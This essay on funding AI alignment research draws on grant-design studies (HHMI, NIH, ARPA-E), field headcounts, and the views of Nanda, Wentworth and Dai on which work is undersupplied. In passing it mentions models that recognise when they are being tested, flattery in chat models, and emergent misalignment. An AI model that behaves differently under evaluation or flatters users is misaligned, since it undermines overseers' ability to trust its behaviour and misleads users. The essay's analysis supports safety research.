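The hardest problem is selection, because HHMI chooses people it expects to do brilliant work. Before their appointments, the investigators had an average of 8.5 papers in the top 1%, compared with 3.7 for the prizewinners. The estimated effect on such papers depends heavily on how one adjusts for selection: it is 162% with no adjustment, 97% with the preferred method and 44% with a simpler before-and-after comparison. None of these methods can adjust for things the jury noticed but the data don't record, such as signs that a scientist was about to try something new. The extra failures are some evidence that HHMI did more than select scientists who would have succeeded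 anyway. But as Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge, the jury may have been good at spotting people who would have taken risks under any grant terms.

HHMI also gives its investigators generous budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH grantees did. This matters little if the aim is a few breakthroughs. A more serious limitation for anyone designing a grant is that HHMI's terms differ from NIH's in length, reviews, freedom and money all at once, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

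### Longer grants by themselves

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked professors at about 150 American universities how a hypothetical grant would change their research. They varied the grant's size and length at random to separate the effects of the two. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Longer grants also made professors less concerned with speed, whether or not they had tenure. All the effects were small. Changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15% to 30% altered the chance that a professor would choose a given strategy by 1 or 2 percentage points.

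The professors didn't value extra time much either. On average they would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to make it last another year, although the typical grant at their universities was $300,000 over three years. Someone with a permanent salary and several other grants has little reason to worry about when one of them ends. A researcher at a small nonprofit whose whole salary comes from the grant would presumably give up more money for the extra year.

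These answers are predictions, and researchers might behave differently after several secure years. But the answers suggest that a funder can't reproduce HHMI's results just by adding two years to its grants. Myers and Tham conclude that the terms affect who applies more than how the winners behave. The effect on who applies could still be large. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) uses the same survey to estimate how productive researchers believe they are, based on how much salary they would give up for more funding or free time. Within a broad field, it estimates that researchers near the top are about 52 times as productive as those near the bottom. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham treat such figures as an upper bound, but even a much smaller gap would make it important to offer terms that the most productive researchers want.

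### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

A funder who wants a particular question studied can issue a call for proposals on it. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used NIH records to estimate how much money it takes to draw scientists away from their existing topics, and found that even small moves are expensive. In an earlier draft, whose abstract appeared in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

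Those numbers imply a usual funding level of about $330,000 a year per scientist. Taken literally, $10 million a year could support 30 scientists on topics they already work on, or get seven or eight of them to switch to nearby topics. The published abstract gives no figure, so this is only a rough estimate of what switching costs.

*Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that scientists mostly answered calls that matched what they were already doing, and that the amount of money on offer mattered much less. Being among the 1% of scientists whose past work was closest to a call had roughly 100 times the effect on applications of being at the 80th percentile of closeness.

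A narrow call for proposals on a neglected alignment problem may attract only the few people who already work on it and some who redescribe their current research to fit. Stating the problem broadly enough for people to bring their own methods would often be cheaper. A funder could also support doctoral students, who have less expertise to abandon.

In Myers's study, the scientists who pursued targeted calls seem to have been more productive, perhaps by enough to more than cover the extra cost. This fits the finding from NIH patents that requested research was slightly more likely to lead to approved drugs. A narrow call is easiest to justify when the funder has good reason to think the question is important and capable people are already close to it.

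### Changing and ending projects at ARPA-E

ARPA-E, the US energy agency modelled on DARPA, supervises its projects much more closely than HHMI does. Programme directors meet each team at least once a quarter and can change its milestones, budget or deadline. They rate a project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed major ones and may not recover. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) examined 440 completed projects to see how directors used these powers.

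ARPA-E's flexibility in managing projects mostly helped them continue. The agency ended 25 of the 440 projects early, about 6%, and added or removed milestones in at least 45%. On average, it extended projects by half a year and raised their budgets by $0.2 million, compared with an average award of $2.3 million.

That may have been reasonable, since about a third of red projects had a better rating by the next quarter. But a rating can also improve because the director removed a milestone the team was going to miss. A funder copying this system should record the original milestones and the reason for each change. Otherwise it cannot tell a project that recovered from one whose target became easier.

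Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, found that ARPA-E's staff reacted more strongly to poor performance than to good. Projects that the staff shortened or cut back produced fewer short-term results than other projects of about the same final size. The staff may have correctly identified the weak projects, or the cuts may have caused some of the shortfall. The data can't distinguish these explanations because there was no matching group of projects without this supervision.

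Close supervision may also let an agency take more risk at the start. In separate work, Goldstein and Kearney found that directors tended to choose proposals that reviewers disagreed about, with no significant loss in short-term performance. Almost half the projects would not have been funded if ARPA-E had picked the highest-scoring proposals. But these findings all rest on the same internal records, and Goldstein and Kearney were also the consultants who analysed those records for the National Academies.

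Manso advises giving researchers freedom. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) argue in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that ARPA-E gives this freedom to the programme director instead, who accepts that some projects will fail. They think the approach works only for missions with measurable goals, and not for basic research. It would suit a goal-directed alignment project with a good proxy task, but would have been a poor fit for Christina Lu's open-ended study of the Assistant.

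Frequent reviews also take up researchers' time. Bertolotti and colleagues report that the median professor would give up $68 of salary to avoid one hour of administration. If each quarterly review takes 15 hours, a year of reviews costs about $4,000 by that measure. This is trivial for a typical ARPA-E project but about 8% of a $50,000 grant.

### Three sets of terms in alignment

Alignment researchers already work under very different terms, as three current arrangements show.

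| | Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | UK AISI's Alignment Project | Google DeepMind's exploratory interpretability projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the funder supports | An organisation | A project | A period of exploration, with one possible extension |
| Who chooses the direction | Resolution | Applicants propose it and UK AISI approves it | The researcher |
| What researchers have to show | For the last $52 million, successful hiring and a need for computing power | Before they start, a relevant and feasible plan | At the end, a proxy task that the findings help with |

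Google DeepMind's two-week target, which makes its terms look the harshest, is much less discouraging for permanent employees than it would be in an outside grant that paid their salaries. If a project fails, the employees lose the project but keep their jobs, as in Manso's model.

Resolution's grant is the closest to an HHMI appointment, because Resolution can drop a failing line of research and move the money to another. But Coefficient Giving's condition is based on hiring, an early measure of growth, while under Manso's model the reward would depend on later research success. The condition is practical, since money for staff is of little use until there are staff to pay. How freely Resolution's researchers can explore will depend mostly on the terms Resolution sets for them.

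The Alignment Project resembles a standard NIH grant more closely, because UK AISI approves a plan before the work begins. That is sensible for goal-directed work, but an exploratory team would also need permission to follow something unexpected without applying again. Betley's team could follow its strange result about insecure code because nobody required it to finish the planned experiment first. A funder could easily write this freedom into a project grant, for example by letting a team spend a fifth of the money on pursuing whatever it discovers.

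### What may not carry over to a young field

Tenure is the clearest difference between alignment and the fields in these studies. Longer grants encouraged risk only among professors whose jobs were safe, and many alignment researchers don't have that security. A funder may have to provide some job security directly, perhaps by copying HHMI, which gives two years of support after a grant ends. Six months of support would cost less and might be enough in a field where people can find other work quickly.

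HHMI also relies on long track records and on eminent scientists to give detailed feedback. Alignment has few people with either the record or the experience, and serving on review panels takes them away from research. ARPA-E needs similar people as programme directors. An alignment funder might lose more than it gained by hiring five of the best researchers to supervise everyone else.

Another problem is that the advantage of HHMI's terms takes four or five years to appear. If the deadline for alignment research has a median of four years, there is at least an even chance that the deadline arrives first. Experiments on AI models are often quicker than experiments in biology, so the advantage might appear sooner in alignment research, but nobody has measured this.

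Myers's estimate of the cost of changing topics could be too high or too low for alignment. A theorist may need less money to switch than a biologist because there is no laboratory to re-equip, but a machine learning engineer may cost far more to attract because AI companies are bidding for the same person.

Funders could learn more about how grant terms affect research by assigning them at random. Suppose UK AISI ran another round with sixty projects and drew lots for their terms after choosing them, so that the terms couldn't affect who applied. Half would face a yearly review that could end the grant, and half would get two guaranteed years and permission to change direction. Sixty projects are too few to compare breakthroughs, but they could show whether the terms change what people attempt. If 6 of the 30 teams facing yearly review and 15 of the 30 with guaranteed funding pursued something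 outside their original plan, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

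## Which kind of work is undersupplied, and who should pay for it

Good grant terms achieve little if the money goes to work the field already has enough of. Experts in alignment research disagree about whether that is exploratory or goal-directed work, partly because nobody has counted how much of each there is.

### Who works on what

The most detailed public headcount comes from Stephen McAleese. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), he lists 67 active organisations and estimates that they have the equivalent of 604 people working full-time on technical AI safety, about twice his estimate for 2022. He judged the size of each organisation from its staff page, LinkedIn and its publications. Adding up his table by research area gives these totals:

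| Research area | Full-time equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations of models | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 14% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| Theory, including the theory of agency | 12 | 2% |
| Everything else | 48 | 8% |

McAleese assigned each organisation to a single area, much as UKRI puts each funding scheme in one bucket. He therefore lists all 40 people he counts at Anthropic under interpretability, although Anthropic has several other safety teams. Commenters thought his figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were too low. One of them noticed that he had consistently raised his estimates for past years, and suggested that the true total might be 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 people.

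Safety teams are a small part of the large AI companies. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field by a research consultancy, compares five companies and puts the safety team at under 5% of staff in the highest and under 1% in the lowest. In March 2026, the columnist Parmy Olson reached a similar result in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), calling the investment in safety roles a "rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems. She counted about 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at four companies, or 3.4%, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column.

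These figures depend heavily on what counts as safety work. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200, while McAleese puts it at 15. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people across the industry work on alignment "in some sense", if the count includes teams that apply RLHF and similar methods to new models.

The Alignment Project covers a wider range of subjects than the companies do, with 60 projects from fields such as mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, for example, will study how rules and incentives affect AI systems, including what happens when developers design a system to forget things. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project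 in July 2025 with just over £15 million, and partners have since added £12 million. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, they would average £450,000 each. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is several times larger than the entire fund, so it can shift the field's balance more than all 60 projects together.

### Why nobody knows the exploratory share

None of these sources shows how much alignment research is exploratory. In its review, Arb Research labels research agendas by general approach, such as engineering or mathematics, and by how difficult a version of the alignment problem they are meant to handle. Neither label describes how researchers choose their next step. According to the review's *Methodology* page, the same person or paper can appear under several of the roughly 70 agendas, and the team did not compile public funding figures.

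A stated theory of change doesn't identify goal-directed work either, because the review provides one even for agendas that look exploratory. One such agenda, "model psychopathology", is a search for strange model behaviour, such as that triggered by fragments of text called glitch tokens. Its theory of change is that these oddities may help researchers develop a theory of how models generalise. That is a reasonable hope, but researchers could say the same of almost any curious observation.

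Published lists probably also understate exploration. Arb Research admits that its list mostly captures work that somebody can already write a paper about, and a team that explores for three months and finds nothing usually doesn't write a paper. The Alignment Project's list has a different bias. UK AISI selected for actionability and helped applicants sharpen their theories of change, so researchers who wanted to explore had good reason to describe their plans as something else.

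A rough count would have to sample projects instead of organisations. An interviewer could pick 100 at random, including abandoned ones, and ask each team what it did the last time a result disrupted its plan. Two people could classify the answers independently. If 30 of the 100 were exploratory, the true share of projects would probably be between 20% and 40%. At two hours per project, about what Arb Research spent on each entry in its review, the interviews would take one person five weeks. The interviewer should also record staff time and computing power, since ten small explorations can cost less than one large engineering project.

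Even a precise share would not show which kind of work is undersupplied, because that depends on what the next grant of each kind would add. UK AISI has some unusually good evidence about this in the 41 shortlisted proposals it turned down. Reviewers could sort those 41 into exploratory and goal-directed work and compare them with the weakest proposals that won. If the rejected exploratory proposals looked better than the weakest goal-directed winners, UK AISI's fund, at least, should support more exploration. The comparison would still rest on reviewers' predictions, but those predictions would be about proposals near the funding cutoff, which are the ones a small change in funding would affect.

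### Nanda on researchers' enjoyment

Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind expect curiosity-driven science to be over-represented relative to its value, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind of work. They would still like some of the field to do it, but they think a typical researcher deciding what to do next should probably move towards something more practical.

This is plausible wherever researchers choose their own projects, as they often do even inside companies. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying, "I very rarely get to have anybody work on anything". If people will accept lower pay or worse prospects to follow their curiosity, a field can end up with more exploration than its results justify.

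But enjoyment is only one influence on what researchers work on. Employers, conferences and grant panels tend to reward measurable results, which favours goal-directed work, and nobody has measured which influence is stronger. Nanda's experience also comes mainly from interpretability, which is about a fifth of McAleese's count. The people who apply RLHF to new models work mostly on whatever the next release needs. There could easily be too much curiosity-driven work in interpretability and too little in the rest of the field. Nanda's team accepts that people are often more productive when they enjoy their work, so moving an enthusiastic explorer to a practical project would lose some of the benefit.

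A laboratory could test the diagnosis by having managers rank exploratory and goal-directed projects before they start. Two years later, it would take the lowest-ranked projects of each kind that went ahead and compare how many decisions they had changed. If the exploratory ones had changed far fewer, Nanda would be right about that laboratory. Comparing all the projects would be misleading, because a few brilliant explorations could raise the average even if the laboratory was doing too much exploration.

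### Wentworth on easy problems

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks the field's main fault is that researchers choose problems they can make progress on instead of problems that matter. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares these researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see better there.

He imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on the Alignment Research Center's problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. She realises, correctly, that she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and has some small results to show, so he stays and funders keep paying him. Bob is visibly producing something, but it is very hard to tell whether it will help humanity survive.

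This process can fill a field with people like Bob even if newcomers have no preference for easy problems. Suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones. Each year, 60% of those still working on hard problems give up, compared with 20% of those on easy ones. After three years, about 6 people are still working on hard problems and 51 on easy ones.

Wentworth describes two further pressures. Some researchers see no way to begin on the hardest part of a problem, so they retreat to an easier version, which they can always find a way to justify. And the heads of AI companies prefer safety experts whose views allow the companies to keep building. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc and giving them a community mostly separate from the existing one.

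This diagnosis is not an argument for exploration, because a curiosity-driven study can be just as easy as a benchmark project. Wentworth wants more goal-directed work on the central problems. A later reviewer found much of his post insightful but objected to this emphasis, and thought that people with well-developed curiosity and taste could do great alignment work without directly trying to solve the problem.

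The most serious objection came from a more hostile reviewer, who argued that much of what Wentworth criticises is sensible attention to tractability. A problem that is ten times as important is a worse choice if a researcher is fifty times less likely to solve it. Wentworth says that his selection process would operate even if the easy problems were the right ones, so the fact that theorists make up only 2% of McAleese's count is weak evidence for Wentworth's view. In his post, he mostly assumes that the field is working on the wrong problems and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. The reviewer also said that he was wrong about the technical background of the researchers at MATS, a large training programme.

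The Alignment Project may provide a partial test of Wentworth's view, because it funds the kind of people he would recruit, such as the physicist Eva Silverstein. If he is right, they should make more headway on central problems than a typical machine learning graduate does. But scientists who answer a call for proposals usually bring the work they already do, and Silverstein had helped to develop her optimiser before she received the grant. They too may be working on problems that suit their existing methods rather than on the central ones.

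Funders would learn more by guaranteeing several very able people three years' pay to work on one hard problem, whatever happened in the first year. Real progress would mean that funders have probably been losing people like Alice too early, while no progress would mean that she was probably right to leave. The Alignment Research Center is close to such a case because it kept going after its first problem went unsolved. Its results on untrained networks are real progress, but they are still a long way from a method for extracting the knowledge in a trained model.

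### Dai on problems that leaders can see

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI risk for many years, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers recognise it, so that they are unlikely to allow a system's release until it seems solved. Solving a legible problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on problems the leaders don't recognise. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value, and that making an unrecognised problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

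The argument depends on leaders waiting, and one commenter doubted they would. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. Anthropic also released Claude Sonnet 4.5 knowing the model often recognised tests.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that if a developer is going to release a system anyway, solving a legible problem first cuts the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. If the developer would have waited for a solution, finding one early brings no such benefit. It only brings the release forward, and the lost time for hidden problems adds 1 point to the risk. If *q* is the chance that the developer would have waited, the average reduction in risk is

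2(1 − *q*) − *q* = 2 − 3*q* percentage points

Solving the legible problem does harm only if *q* is above two thirds. If the lost time added 4 points instead of 1, solving the problem would do harm whenever *q* was above one third.

Dai also discusses a reply he attributes to Christiano, that people may need to solve legible problems, as with RLHF, before they can tackle hidden ones. Another commenter shared Dai's distrust of legible work for a different reason and argued that it often makes hidden problems worse, with RLHF as the main example. This worry would remain even if no developer ever waited for legible problems to be solved.

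Somebody with access to companies' release records could check Dai's assumption. For each major release, they would list the safety problems the developer knew about, then note whether any delayed the release and, if so, whether the delay ended because someone had solved the problem. If developers usually release on schedule with known problems unsolved, there is little reason to avoid legible work. But that finding would also weaken Dai's case for making hidden problems legible, since leaders who ignore problems they can already see will probably ignore new ones too.

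### Three projects under the three diagnoses

The three diagnoses conflict less than they first appear to, because each compares a different pair of alternatives. Applied to particular projects, they would probably lead to this advice:

| Project | Nanda | Wentworth | Dai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce flattery in today's chat models | More, if the test is sound | Less | Less |
| Get a model to reveal that someone has tampered with the cameras | Little, until there is a proxy task | More | Probably more |
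| Look for dangers that no existing test covers | Some, within a time box | More, if they are central | More |

Nanda, Wentworth and Dai could therefore all support some exploratory work that turns an unnoticed danger into a problem researchers can test, as Betley's team did with emergent misalignment. They disagree most about goal-directed work on familiar faults such as flattery. A philanthropist can often avoid settling that dispute, because users complain about flattery and companies have commercial reasons to pay for fixing it.

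### Nelson, Arrow and the wrong kind of subsidy

The economist Richard Nelson explained in 1959 why companies are much less willing to pay for basic research than for applied research. A basic discovery often has practical value in many fields, but the company that paid for it works in only a few of them. The company therefore has little reason to count the value to others when deciding what to fund.

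Kenneth Arrow added in 1962 that information is hard to sell. Buyers can't judge what it's worth without seeing it, and after seeing it they have no need to pay. Once it exists, others can use it at almost no cost, so it does the most good if everyone has it free, but then nobody earns anything by producing it. Companies also can't insure themselves against failed research, so they turn down some risky projects that would be worthwhile for society.

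These arguments suggest that governments should subsidise research, but subsidising every kind equally can go wrong. In this invented example, each project costs 10.

| | Basic project | Good applied project | Poor applied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to society | 30 | 15 | 9 |
| Share the company captures | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Benefit to the company | 6 | 12 | 7.2 |
| Funded without a subsidy? | No | Yes | No |
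| Funded if the government pays 30% of any project? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Funded if it pays 49% of basic and 11% of applied projects? | Yes | Yes | No |

The 30% subsidy wastes money on a good applied project that the company would have funded anyway, and it leads the company to fund a poor one that costs more than it is worth. The basic project, which is the best of the three, still doesn't get done.

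The rates of 49% and 11% come from *Back to Basics*, in which Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde (2019) fitted a model of the economy to data on French companies from 2000 to 2006. Following Nelson, they reasoned that a company active in many industries can use more of its own basic discoveries, and found that such companies do put a larger share of their research into basic work. From this pattern and others, they estimated that companies fail to capture 68% of the spillovers that basic research creates across industries. In the model, companies spend roughly the right amount on research overall, but too little on basic research and slightly too much on applied research, so a uniform subsidy adds to the excess spending on applied research.

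In practice, companies would relabel applied research as basic to get the higher rate, but Akcigit and colleagues found that separate rates were still worthwhile unless companies mislabelled about half of it. The percentages depend on the model and on French industry, so an alignment funder shouldn't copy them. The general warning still applies, because a donor who pays part of the cost of any alignment project a company proposes will mostly pay for things the company wanted anyway.

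### How AI developers differ

An AI developer has more reason to fund basic research than most companies do. A general-purpose model serves many industries, so a discovery about how models work can improve nearly everything the developer sells. This may be partly why Anthropic funds exploratory work like that of Jack Lindsey's team.

A developer can also gain when rivals use its safety research, because every AI company would suffer if one of them caused a disaster. A drug company, by contrast, loses sales if a competitor copies its discovery. The shared risk gives AI developers a reason to publish, in addition to attracting staff and improving their reputation. For the year to November 2025, Arb Research lists 21 safety outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind, 13 from OpenAI, 6 from Meta and none from xAI. The list is selective, so these counts are only a rough guide to who publishes.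 Developers have more reason to keep a method secret if it also improves their products.

The harm from a catastrophe would fall mostly on people outside the company, which looks like an extreme case of Nelson's problem. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion would lose everything in a catastrophe, and a project would lower the chance of one by 0.01 percentage points. That reduction is worth $100 million to the company's owners, so a company that cared only about them would turn the project down at $200 million, even though it would be worth far more than that to the world.

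Hardly any alignment project costs $100 million. If a company turns down such a project at $1 million, spillovers can't be the main reason, because the project would be an excellent investment for the owners alone. The company may doubt that the project would work, expect a rival to cause the catastrophe anyway, or need the researchers and processors for its next release. An outside grant would not change the company's view of the danger or free up many processors.

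Developers also control access to the strongest models before release, which outside funders cannot simply buy. Lindsey's team could audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release because it worked at Anthropic. An outside group can study the activations of models whose developers publish the parameters, but these models may behave differently from the strongest closed ones. Some of the most promising exploration, the first look inside a new kind of model, therefore requires a developer's cooperation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all support the Alignment Project, and the British government could ask such partners for research access as well as money.

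### What each funder is placed to support

Who should pay depends more on who wants the result and who controls the models than on whether the work is exploratory.

| | Needs unreleased models | Can use public models, or none |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers want the result for their products** | Developers | Developers |
| **Developers have little use for the result** | Governments or philanthropists, once they have secured access | Governments, philanthropists and universities |

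Independent checks are an exception. Developers may badly want a favourable safety assessment, but somebody else should pay the assessor, because an assessor who depends on the developer's money has a reason to be lenient.

Developers are well placed to fund safeguards for their own models and early exploration inside new ones. But they can't be relied on to fund work that competes with a release for computing power, as OpenAI's Superalignment team discovered. They also have a conflict of interest over research that might show a release should be delayed.

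Governments have the strongest reason to pay for research with spillovers, since many of the benefits go to their own citizens. They can also support a subject for decades and require access by law. However, officials must justify each grant to the public, which is easier with a clear plan than with an open question. The Alignment Project partly solves Nelson's problem, because several companies contribute to research that all of them can use. But about a fifth of its £27 million comes from OpenAI, and a fund that relied much more heavily on one company might hesitate to support research that could embarrass that company.

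Philanthropists can move faster and take more risk, as Coefficient Giving did with Resolution. They can also pay for findings that neither companies nor ministers will welcome. The danger is that so much depends on one donor's judgement. Coefficient Giving funded Arb Research's review, the best-known survey of the field, as well as much of the work the review describes.

Before making a grant, a philanthropist should ask whether a developer would otherwise pay for the work. Suppose a developer would fund a project on flattery with 80% probability and an open-ended theoretical project with 10% probability, and would spend any money it saved on products. On average, a donor would then add 20% of the flattery project's value by funding it, and 90% of the theoretical project's. The theoretical project is the better grant if it is more than about 22% as valuable as the flattery project. The same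 reasoning favours goal-directed work that has no commercial use, such as proving that a popular safeguard can't work.

Universities have little money of their own for alignment, but they pay permanent salaries and train students, so they are suited to questions that may take ten years. University groups account for about 130 of the 604 people in McAleese's count. But their researchers are short of computing power, have little access to the strongest models, and depend on regular publication for their careers. A government or philanthropist can get good value by paying for a tenured professor's students and computing power, because the university already pays the professor's salary.

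The rule of equal marginal returns applies to all these funders' combined spending, but each funder sees only its own applicants. With the applicants' permission, UK AISI could offer its 41 unsuccessful shortlisted proposals to philanthropists. Its reviewers have already done most of the evaluation, and a philanthropist who can decide within weeks could fund the best proposals before the teams move on.
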